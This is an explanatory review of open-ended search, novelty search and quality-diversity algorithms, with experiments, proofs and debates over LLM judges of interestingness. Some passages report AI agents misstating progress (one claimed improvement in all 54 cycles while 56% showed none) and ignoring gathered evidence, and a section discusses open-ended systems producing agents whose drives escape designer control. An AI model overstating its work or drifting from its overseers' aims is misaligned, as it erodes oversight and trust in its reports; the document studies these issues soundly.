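# Open-ended search guided by novelty and interestingness instead of a fixed objective

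## How a search can run without a fixed goal

Open-ended search is computer search meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no final target. The search keeps candidates that differ from earlier ones, surprise somebody, or strike a judge as interesting, and builds new candidates from them. Most search programs instead look for whatever comes closest to a goal set by a programmer, such as the shortest delivery route through forty towns. The idea of open-ended search took shape in artificial life and evolutionary computation, two fields that imitate biological variation and selection in software. Researchers there wanted to know why nature has kept producing new things for billions of years while their simulated worlds stopped doing so after a while. More recently, researchers have used large language models to judge what is worth pursuing, both in simulated worlds and in programs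 that carry out research.

Novelty alone is too weak a standard, since random noise is always new in its details. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) therefore define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The output must stay novel, which means that less predictable items always lie further ahead. It must also be learnable, which means that seeing more of the past makes a later item easier to predict. They give the example of a television showing static, which is not open-ended because it stops being novel once the observer has worked out that it is static. Switching the television repeatedly to arbitrary new kinds of noise would keep it novel, but it still wouldn't be open-ended, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. On this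 definition, what counts as interesting also depends on the observer, because observers differ in which features of the output they care to predict.

### The loop and its evaluator

Searches with a goal and searches without one both run as a loop. The program proposes a candidate, evaluates it, keeps or discards it, and makes the next candidates out of what it kept. A candidate may be a robot controller, a picture, a theorem or a research paper. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) reviews a family of algorithms that seek many different solutions, each the best of its kind, and gives the loop in four steps:

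1. A selection operator picks stored candidates, and the program alters them.
2. The program runs the altered candidates and records how well each performed and how it behaved.
3. Each newcomer may enter the collection, depending on what the collection already holds.
4. The program updates the scores, novelty among them, that will guide the next selection.

The loop usually ends after a set number of rounds, and the output is the whole collection, which researchers call an archive. The scheme comes from *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017), which showed that existing algorithms of this family are particular settings of it. The scheme separates the rule for picking parents from the rule for storing finds, so a programmer can change either one independently.

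Much of the loop's direction comes from the evaluator, which is whatever scores or filters candidates, whether a formula, a test, a model or a person. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) shows how much the choice of evaluator matters with the example of someone trying to reach the 100th floor of a building. The lift is the better way up, but waiting for it brings no immediate progress, while climbing the stairs does. Suppose a program has to discover this by trial, and each candidate is a set of instructions that a visitor follows for ten minutes.

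Suppose the program scores each visitor by a fixed measure, the height at which the visitor ends up. A visitor on the ninth-floor landing scores higher than one still waiting for the elevator in the lobby, so the program breeds faster and faster stair climbers, none of whom reaches the 100th floor in the time allowed. This is called deception, which occurs when candidates that score closer to the goal lead the search away from reaching it. Waiting in the lobby was a stepping stone, an intermediate find that makes a later one reachable whether or not the two are similar, but the program discarded it because it scored low on height.

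Instead of scoring visitors by height, the program can score them by how far their finishing place lies from the places where earlier visitors finished. The first visitor to reach the ninth floor by the stairs scores well and the fiftieth hardly at all, so the search moves on to the car park, the kitchens and eventually the inside of the lift. It will also spend a good deal of time in unhelpful places such as broom cupboards. The results depend heavily on the behaviour descriptor, the few measured features used to tell whether two candidates differ. If the program records only floor numbers, it can't distinguish a visitor standing at the lobby lift doors from one asleep on a lobby sofa.

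The remaining option is to rely on a judge's opinion of what is interesting. A person or a language model reads a description of where each visitor ended up and picks the most promising one. Language models train on texts that mention many lifts, so a model would probably pick the visitor at the lift doors, even though that visitor's height is still zero. It might pick the same visitor even if the lift were out of order.

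### What makes an objective checkable

Anyone can check whether the visitor has reached the 100th floor by reading the number on the wall, whichever evaluator guides the program. Reaching that floor is a checkable objective, meaning that a test, proof or measurement can show whether it has been met without relying on opinion. Solving a sudoku is another example, and checking a solution takes much less time than finding one.

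Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei's example of a problem with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. An objective can lack some of these properties and still be checkable. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but measuring whether it benefits the general population would take years, which is too long for a search loop to wait on every round.

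A criterion can also be exact and still guide a search badly. The visitor's height was measurable to the centimetre, but it sent the search up the stairs. And a result can pass a check without being worth having. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a machine could list true theorems for ever, and mathematicians would want hardly any of them. Gangloff adds that programs now generate ideas and conjectures faster than anyone can read them, which makes selection the bottleneck.

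### Steering, admission and certification

An evaluator can do three jobs in the loop: choose what to try next (steering), decide what enters the archive (admission), and establish that a result is true or that a device works (certification). These jobs can use different criteria, so a system can steer without a fixed goal and still use a check to certify results.

Novelty search is guided by distance from past finds instead of a fixed goal. In Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the program breeds from the candidates that behave most differently from their predecessors, and adds a candidate to the permanent archive when its novelty passes a threshold. Neither decision uses the goal. But Lehman and Stanley also write that, to know when to stop, the program must check whether each individual meets the goal criteria, which in their maze task means checking whether the robot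 has reached the end point.

The later system *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) makes the same division, with a language model guiding exploration. It builds on Go-Explore, an algorithm for games and robot control that stores the situations it has reached and returns to promising ones. Go-Explore's programmers had to write rules by hand for what counted as promising or new. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one rule checked whether the player had reached a new place, or a known one with more keys. *Intelligent Go-Explore* replaces these rules with GPT-4, using separate prompts to have it choose which stored situation to return to, choose the next action, and judge whether a new situation is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive.

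Success was judged independently of GPT-4. In one test task, the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, so a simple calculation can check each solution, which makes the results credible. The system solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations each, on average 70.8% faster than a standard exhaustive search.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets the program invent the tasks as well. A language model looks at a sample of archived tasks and proposes the next one in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A model then writes the code for the simulated world and for the reward on which a robot will train. A second check for interest compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little. If the proposal passes, the robot trains on it, and a success detector decides whether the robot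 managed it. Tasks enter the archive whether or not the robot solves them. Those it still fails after a set number of attempts are kept, marked as failures, because they help the model pitch later proposals at the right difficulty.

The detector can establish only that the robot crossed the bridge. The system relies on the model's assessment of whether the crossing was worthwhile and has no further test of that assessment.

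The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, automates research from idea to finished manuscript. It runs real experiments and gets measured results, but it has no comparable test of whether the manuscript adds to what people know.

### Three answers to one question

Measures of novelty and judges of interestingness can evidently keep a search running. It is unclear whether they remove the need for a checkable objective, or whether a search without one produces results that only look like discoveries.

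Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who devised novelty search, hold that fixed goals hinder a search because "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the stepping stones to a great discovery seldom resemble it. Humans descend from flatworms, but a selector looking for human-like creatures would have had no reason to keep a flatworm. A program that rewards resemblance to the goal therefore discards the stepping stones it needs, and the more ambitious the goal, the less useful its score is as a guide. Rewarding whatever is different at least preserves those stepping stones.

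Lehman and Stanley reject the objection that novelty is just one more objective. They reply that an objective specifies a region where the search should go, while novelty favours no region and what counts as novel changes with every find. They also say that novelty search won't solve every problem. They argue mainly against using an objective to guide the search, and in their experiments they could always tell whether the robot had got out of the maze.

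Jeff Clune, Jenny Zhang and their colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, also object to fixed goals, but they distrust formulas for novelty too. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program can satisfy a novelty formula with endless trivial variations. Another common guide is learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. It has the same weakness, because an agent could keep learning to lay out silverware in slightly new arrangements forever. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

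*OMNI* proposes using a language model to judge what is interesting instead of writing a formula for it. People often write about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on that writing has learned the distinction and can guide the search in place of a fixed goal. In the modest version of this claim, the model guides the search and something else checks the results, while in the strong version the model's approval is the only check. *OMNI* needs only the modest version, because its game worlds can detect whether the agent succeeded. *Hyperagents* (2026), on programs that improve their own methods of improvement, draws on this line of work.

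Critics of automated research are concerned with the strong form, where they say a loop without an outside check fills up with plausible, unverified output. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems are better at producing things that resemble research than at verifying them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in psychology. A system asked for ways to improve self-control retrieves the older, positive literature on ego depletion and misses the later work that discredited it. It writes up a plausible programme of "AI-optimised ego-depletion interventions", and an automated evaluator rewards the proposal for its novelty, social relevance and citations. Later systems then cite the result as independent evidence. An evaluator without access to a fresh experiment would have trouble stopping any of these steps.

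In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent make repeated changes to a piece of work and scored each change with simulated users the agent could not access. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured gain was zero or negative in 56% of them. They also tried a stricter judge, which read the whole work, every change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes this judge accepted, 44% made the work worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge's false approvals fell to zero. This small pilot needs repeating with other models and tasks, but it suggests that a model judge can verify success when it can see the evidence, and that a more careful judge does not make up for evidence it cannot see.

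Some critics think that even checking outcomes is not enough. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks and found that in 68% of the reasoning records the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. Checking only the final answer would miss this whenever the answer was correct. The exact rate is not reliable, because a model did the labelling and the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) were all well behind the best of late 2026. The critics' objection is weaker for a proof that passes a checker, since muddled reasoning along the way doesn't affect whether the theorem holds. It is stronger for a result that nobody will test for years, such as a claim about self-control, because readers have to judge it mostly by the quality of the reasoning.

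### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem about search proves what follows from its assumptions, but not whether a given problem meets them. A controlled experiment can compare how often a search succeeds on the same task under different evaluators, but it requires a known measure of success, which real discovery often lacks. Comparing model judges with people measures how much they agree, but the people may all make the same mistake.

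Peer review tests whether a paper can get past reviewers, which depends partly on chance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice gave the same submissions to two separate committees, and that a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues instead ask researchers with an unpublished paper to grade an agent's attempt at the same question. These graders know the subject thoroughly, but they know that a machine wrote the attempt, and they may prefer their own approach.

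Audits check the work behind a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for methodological flaws in machine-made research. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Proofs, working programs and laboratory measurements give the firmest evidence that a particular result holds, but they are available only for questions that somebody has put in checkable form. Kirgis and colleagues point out that much of research is getting questions into that form: choosing the hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle them, and noticing when an approach has failed.

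## Arguments and theorems about searching without an objective

### The case against ambitious goals

Lehman and Stanley begin their case against objectives with how a search program scores candidates. Nobody can measure how many improvements separate a clumsy simulated robot from one that walks, so the programmer scores something measurable, such as how far the robot gets before it falls. That score is only a guess about which robots are closer to walking. Early robots all fall over, so the top scorer is the one that falls farthest forward, and breeding from it produces robots that fall even farther.

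Lehman and Stanley think such guesses usually go wrong when the goal is ambitious, because the stepping stones to it seldom resemble it and a program that breeds only from high scorers discards them. They quote John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon resemble the phenomenon. A more distant goal has more stepping stones, and the early ones resemble it least, so the score is least informative at the start of the search. They conclude that direct search may never reach some goals.

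Rewarding novelty is meant to keep the stepping stones without anyone having to recognise them. For example, once the program has found a few ways for a robot to fall, another fall gets little reward, so the robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while.

Programmers already dealt with misleading scores by keeping populations varied, setting a series of easier goals first, pursuing several objectives at once, or making candidates compete with each other. Lehman and Stanley reply that none of these methods works if the score is uninformative enough, and that setting easier goals requires knowing the intermediate steps in advance. They also cite Wolpert and Macready's theorem that no search method works well on every problem. But the theorem applies to novelty search too, so it isn't a reason to prefer novelty to an objective.

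The argument's weak point is its definition of deception. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time, so following the score fails on deceptive problems by definition. Their substantive claim is that ambitious problems are nearly always deceptive, and they support it largely with examples from history. Evolution produced humans without aiming at them. Mathematics and technology have no final theory or machine that everyone is working towards. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, the close ancestors of a picture of a car did not look like cars.

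Such examples are easy to choose after the fact. Humans can be traced back to a flatworm, but other flatworms have descendants that are still flatworms. The examples also omit aimless tinkering that came to nothing and things people achieved by aiming at them. Showing that undirected search does better would require a list of directed and undirected attempts, drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. Lehman and Stanley have no such list, and they call this part of their evidence "inductive". They instead run novelty search and an objective-driven search on the same tasks and count the failures of both. This addresses the selection problem, but only for tasks about as hard as a maze or a simulated walker. They say that novelty search "pales in comparison" to what natural evolution has achieved.

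Many people in history have also had goals. Lehman and Stanley accept this, but reply that these goals are diverse and conflicting, so society as a whole has no single one. However, this argument supports pursuing many objectives in parallel at least as well as it supports having none. They have a better reply to the objection that reproduction is evolution's objective. Large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so by that measure most of what people admire in evolution was a step backwards.

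The argument doesn't cover modest goals, and its authors grant that objective-based search "does indeed succeed in some cases". If a goal is one or two steps away, resemblance to it is probably a decent guide, but the argument gives no way to tell beforehand how far away a goal is. Lehman and Stanley also argue that a deceptive goal halts the search too early, while an undeceptive one ends innovation once the search reaches it. The second outcome isn't a problem for someone who only wants to reach the goal.

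### Where a search for novelty ends up

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, proposed a model of which behaviours novelty search explores when it has no goal. They assert that in the long run it behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours, covering every region equally. This would be useful because a program can't sample behaviours directly. It can only change the instructions that produce them, and thousands of different instructions may drive a robot into the same wall. Picking instructions at random would produce that crash repeatedly, whereas novelty search soon stops rewarding it.

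They checked that the model was consistent with one classical novelty-search experiment, but this does not prove it. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) later described the tendency towards uniform sampling as already "shown", which seems too strong given that single check.

If the model is right, how useful uniform coverage is depends on the size of the space. With each feature in the behaviour descriptor divided into ten bins, two features give 100 cells and ten features give ten billion. If exactly one cell contains what the user wants, uniform sampling takes 100 trials on average to hit it in the small space and ten billion in the large one. In a million trials, the program could visit every cell in the small space ten thousand times, but it would reach at most one in ten thousand cells in the large one.

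In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) grew archives by accepting only points far enough from all earlier ones. They drew a small ball around each accepted point and measured how much of the space the balls filled. The balls filled about 43% in two dimensions but only 0.5% in six, where a plain grid filled 3.9% and the best possible arrangement fills 37%. Growth also slowed as the archive got larger, because a larger share of its points lay in the interior, where altering them rarely yields anything new. Breeding only from the most recent tenth of the archive made it spread faster but left holes.

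Bowman and Grindrod describe the two goals they traded off, reaching outward and leaving no large gaps, as "meta-objectives" of novelty search. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* finds a similar pair in simplified versions of the algorithm, covering the space and packing the archive efficiently, and argues that they make the search converge. This complicates Lehman and Stanley's claim that novelty isn't just another objective, because the archive as a whole can still get better at meeting these goals.

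Real searches can also fall well short of even coverage. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, built a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. The researchers tested each combination of distance measure (straight-line or along the curve) and mutation type (biased towards the outside or unbiased) 20 times, for 1,000 generations without an archive. The search covered the whole spiral only when it used distance along the curve and unbiased mutations. With straight-line distance and biased mutations, adding a large archive could still produce full coverage, by pushing the search outward first and then back towards the centre. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed, and reliable success took more than 1,000.

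A search can cover only a small space in a reasonable time, so someone has to choose the few features that define that space, and this choice gives the search much of its direction. In *Abandoning Objectives*, for example, the maze program compared robots by where they finished. The exit was one possible finishing place, so a program that kept finding new ones was bound to reach it eventually. If the program had compared robots by how often they turned left, it could have kept finding new behaviors without any robot getting near the exit.

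Other researchers have drawn the same conclusion from practice. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls choosing the descriptor the most challenging part of novelty search, and reports that the method "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) deals with large or irrelevant behaviour spaces by reintroducing a task score alongside novelty. *Agent Spaces* (2021) goes further and argues that exploration, diversity and eventual reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

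That last judgement seems a little harsh. The maze programmer had to know that position mattered, but not the route, and a score based on straight-line distance to the exit would have misled the search. Choosing a descriptor takes less knowledge than writing a score that leads all the way to the goal, but the programmer still has to supply some knowledge before the search begins.

### What the running-time proofs cover

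Mathematicians have proved more about quality-diversity algorithms, which score solutions but compare each one only with others that behave similarly. The most popular, MAP-Elites, divides the behaviour space into cells and stores the best solution found in each. A new solution competes only with the one stored in its cell. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a standard evolutionary algorithm, in which a new solution replaces the worst one in the population if it scores better. Both algorithms use the same population size and the same mutations, so any difference in running time would come from the cells. Running time here means the average number of solutions an algorithm must score before it finds a good enough one.

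One of their problem classes is choosing at most k items out of n when each addition helps less the more items one already has. Placing sensors is an example, since a new sensor partly covers ground that others already watch. Qian and colleagues used the number of chosen items as the behaviour descriptor, which gives one cell for the best single item, one for the best pair, and so on. The proof then follows a path through the cells:

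1. The program works its way down to the empty set by dropping items, which takes on the order of n² log n rounds.
2. From any set on the path, some single addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible value.
3. In each round, the program picks the right parent with probability at least 1/(n + 1) and makes exactly the right addition with probability at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Each step up therefore takes at most en(n + 1) rounds on average.
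4. After k steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is less than 1/e, or 37%. The program has reached at least 63% of the best possible value.

For ten items out of a hundred, this is at most about 420,000 rounds, compared with about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction for the whole class. The theorem also covers functions that only roughly have diminishing returns, but the guarantee weakens as they get further from having them.

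The standard algorithm can get stuck on the same class. Qian and colleagues describe a network of two groups of points, in which every point in one group is linked to every point in the other. The task is to choose points that touch as many links as possible, and the number allowed equals the size of the smaller group. Choosing the whole smaller group touches every link. Choosing the same number of points from the larger group touches only about half, and swapping a few of them for points in the smaller group lowers the total. On this network, the standard algorithm's average running time grows exponentially with the number of points.

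The other class of problems is set cover, where each set has a weight and the task is to cover every element with the smallest total weight. Suppose there are 20 elements, one set of weight about two million that covers them all, and 20 sets of weight 1 that cover one element each. A population that holds only the heavy set can improve only if a single mutation removes that set and adds all 20 light ones. MAP-Elites uses the number of covered elements as its descriptor, so it keeps light partial covers in separate cells and builds on them. The theorem guarantees a cover whose weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum for m elements, which is about four times the minimum for 20.

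These results are good evidence that storing inferior solutions of a different kind can provide stepping stones. They are much weaker evidence for searching without an objective, because MAP-Elites uses the objective in every cell. The descriptors also suit the problems suspiciously well. Counting chosen items or covered elements tracks the same steps that a simple greedy method takes, and the proofs are explicitly modelled on that method. Simply adding the best remaining item ten times gives the same 63% guarantee after 955 evaluations.

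Qian and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm's average running time is exponential by considering an extremely unlikely start, in which one bad solution takes over the entire population. Escaping takes so long that even the tiny probability of such a start makes the average enormous. The proof therefore doesn't establish how often an ordinary run gets stuck, although this may well happen often.

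Similar proofs exist for other problems. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) had already proved the 63% guarantee for exact diminishing returns. It also showed that MAP-Elites finds the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points in polynomial time, if the descriptor is the number of unconnected pieces in the network. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) proves that quality diversity search can efficiently find the shortest path between every pair of points. That problem requires many solutions, so the choice of cells is less contrived, but the search still minimises the length of each path.

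### Novelty and learnability for an observer

None of these theorems can tell whether a search is producing anything interesting. Hughes and colleagues try to make that question precise by putting the two requirements of their definition of open-endedness into formulas. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

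- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The conditions refer to endless sequences, so no experiment can confirm them outright. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit, which they put at about a month of training for AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A Go program's successive strategies would be novel to an average player, who would at some point stop learning from them, but not to an oracle that knows perfect play.

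Random noise fails the novelty condition, because E[ℓ(t, T)] is the same for every later item.

Trivial variations are harder to exclude. If they all come from a fixed stock, such as every way of laying a table with twelve forks, the observer eventually learns the stock and novelty runs out. But consider a machine that tosses the same bent coin once on the first day, twice on the second, and so on forever. Suppose the observer's error is the number of bits needed to correct its prediction of a whole day's tosses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, each toss adds at least 0.47 bits on average, so later days are always harder to predict. The observer also improves with experience, because its estimate of the bias gets more accurate. Both conditions hold, so the machine counts as open-ended. Measuring the error per toss would exclude it, so the result depends on the choice of ℓ, which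 the definition uses to represent the observer's interests. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge a related problem when they warn that an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

Consistent falsehoods can easily meet this definition of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues illustrate it with a student who reads another laboratory's papers, finds later ones ever more surprising, and predicts each one better after reading more of the earlier ones. If the laboratory invented its results but made each one build on the last, the student's errors could follow exactly the same course, because ℓ measures only how well the prediction matches the paper, not whether the paper is true. A long fantasy saga could qualify in the same way. Hughes and colleagues rightly say elsewhere that a system capable of new knowledge must interact with "a source of evidence", but neither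 formula includes this requirement.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress is an older account of interest. In it, an agent stores its observations in as short a code as it can, and its reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds a better code for the same observations. Hughes and colleagues also give a compression version of their definition, in which later items need more bits and a longer history reduces the bits needed for any given item. The bent coin passes that version as well. Schmidhuber's measure handles the coin better, because once the agent has a good estimate of the bias, further tosses hardly improve the code and the reward fades. His measure also gives no reward for static, because no code can shorten it.

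An agent rewarded for compression progress can still earn reward from an endless supply of small, learnable patterns, such as rolls of wallpaper that each have a new design it can work out in a minute. It would also be rewarded for learning the rules of a consistent body of invented findings, because such a body is compressible. But if the agent takes its own measurements, a false theory predicts them badly and makes the code longer. In either account, whether interest is a good guide to truth depends on where the data come from.

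### Creativity against control

A search that covers the space of behaviours evenly will also reach behaviours nobody wanted. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that creativity and control are in tension in such systems because what the designer wants differs from what the search rewards. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes that general intelligence will emerge from an artificial world rewards something else, such as survival, on the theory that intelligence will follow. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents acquire drives of their own, which may match neither the reward nor the designer's goal.

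Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is human evolution. Selection favoured survival and reproduction, partly through drives such as hunger and sexual desire. People now use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this drift, because they think much of what people value, including justice and love, exists because humans stopped serving the incentive that produced them. This view conflicts with the usual aim in AI safety of keeping a system's drives close to a specified objective. A designer of open-ended search may want its products to move beyond the reward, but has no assurance that the change will be good.

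Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, an agency decides what everyone works on and who may know about it, and progress suffers. The comparison makes a trade-off between control and progress plausible but doesn't measure it. Evidence from living things is mixed on whether people can control the products of an open-ended process. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape such products afterwards. But cane toads, which people released in Australia to control a pest, left the pest alone and devastated the local ecology. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

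Later authors have mostly accepted the tension but disagreed about what follows from it. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together, partly because a system that nobody can direct isn't much use either. They add that if humans could no longer understand the system's products, it would stop being open-ended for them because it would no longer be learnable. That follows from their definition, but the system would still keep running. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes a stricter line. It argues that constraints that worked early in a search can lose their effect as the system changes, so designers would have to keep revising them. It also treats alignment as a different problem in open-ended systems, because values that nobody wrote down as an objective can shift while the system runs.

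Much of this disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet, but parts of it can be tested now. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed time, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. They also propose a simple benchmark for novelty search, in which the program must discover as many new robot behaviours as it can without ever trying one that makes the robot crash into a wall.

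## Experiments on finding many different solutions

Novelty search needs a number for how different a candidate is from what came before. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, took the average distance between the candidate's behaviour and the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

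Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ is the closest past behaviour, μ₂ the next closest, and so on up to μₖ. The programmer chooses k and the distance measure.

Suppose each behaviour is a single number, the past behaviours are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k is 2. A candidate at 3 is 1 away from 2 and 2 away from 1, so it scores the average, 1.5. A candidate at 6 is 4 away from both 2 and 10, so it scores 4 and the program is more likely to breed from it. Adding 6 to the archive lowers the scores of nearby candidates, so one at 7 then scores 2 instead of 4.

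The experiments used k = 15. The program lowered the novelty threshold for entering the archive by 5% after 2,500 evaluations without a new entry, and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that period. Because the threshold adjusts this way, the archive tends to keep growing regardless of what the search finds, so its size is poor evidence of the quality of the results.

### Mazes and a walking robot

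The first test used a simulated robot in a maze, controlled by a small neural network. Six sensors measured the distance to nearby walls, and four more acted as a compass pointing to the exit. The networks were evolved with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT with the same settings. The first rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, the second rewarded them for finishing close to the exit, and the third assigned scores at random. Each run had up to 250,000 evaluations, each a single robot's attempt at the maze.

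Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit. In the hard maze, the search also had to find robots that finished much farther from the exit before it could find one that reached it. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley added a version of the hard maze with two walls removed, so that robots could leave it.

| | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
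| Medium maze, average evaluations | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, average evaluations when solved | 35,109 | – | – |
| Hard maze with two walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, search guided by closeness to the exit did no better than chance, while search guided by novelty almost always succeeded. Both methods worked on the medium maze, but novelty search was about three times as fast and produced networks with about a third as many connections.

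Lehman and Stanley counted a run as solved when a robot finished within five units of the exit. The novelty score did not use this test, but the results in the table depended on it. If nothing stopped the program, it could keep finding robots that stop in slightly different places indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley remark that each of these robots technically has a new ability, but one that a human observer would find "underwhelming".

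The mazes were also designed to mislead any search that headed straight for the exit. A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would probably not have misled the search, but calculating that distance requires knowing the route. The experiment therefore shows that novelty can beat a misleading objective, and that an objective can be misleading even when it seems natural.

The 2011 paper also varied the behaviour descriptor on the hard maze. Performance did not drop significantly even when the descriptor recorded the robot's position 200 times per trip, which gives a 400-dimensional space that seems far too large to cover. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen found something similar with groups of robots in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, and offer a good explanation. A robot can't jump from one corner to the opposite one between recordings, so the trips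 it can make fill only a small part of the space. Lehman and Stanley add that NEAT tries simple networks first, and erratic wandering usually requires a complicated one.

Cruder descriptors also worked. With the maze divided into a four-by-four grid, the program distinguished only 16 finishing places, yet it still found the exit after about 117,000 evaluations on average. Describing each robot only by its distance from the exit did much worse, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance from the exit get the same description, even if one is stuck in a dead end and another is on the right path.

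Removing the two outer walls reduced the success of novelty search the most, from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100. That is not significantly better than the 2 in 100 that succeeded when the search rewarded closeness to the exit. Every stopping place outside the maze is new, and a robot can reach one without learning to steer around obstacles. The outer walls had evidently helped guide the search, as an objective would, by limiting what could count as new.

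The walking experiment is harder to interpret because Lehman and Stanley did not test random scores on it. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search travelled 6.8.

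To measure novelty, the program recorded how far the robot's centre of mass had moved at each second and squared these distances. On an open floor, a robot that gets farther than all the others also differs from them, and squaring exaggerates the difference, since 2 metres becomes 4 and 4 metres becomes 16. So the novelty score also rewarded distance indirectly. In addition, it rewarded moving differently along the way, which may be what helped. In 80% of the novelty runs the robot found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

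### Breeding the same pictures again

If objectives hinder search, an accidental discovery should be harder to reach when it is made the target. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this with six pictures that visitors had already bred on Picbreeder. Visitors to that site see 15 pictures at a time and choose which to breed from, and they can also continue from any picture that someone else has published. A small network generates each picture by mapping each pixel's position to a shade of grey, and NEAT alters the networks.

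Woolley and Stanley kept the algorithm and the type of network, but replaced the visitors with a formula that scored how closely each candidate matched the target picture, pixel by pixel. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations. The search reproduced the simplest picture in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reproduced a warped pattern, a butterfly or a skull. Visitors had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, about 1,100 pictures in total, while each failed run generated 4.5 million.

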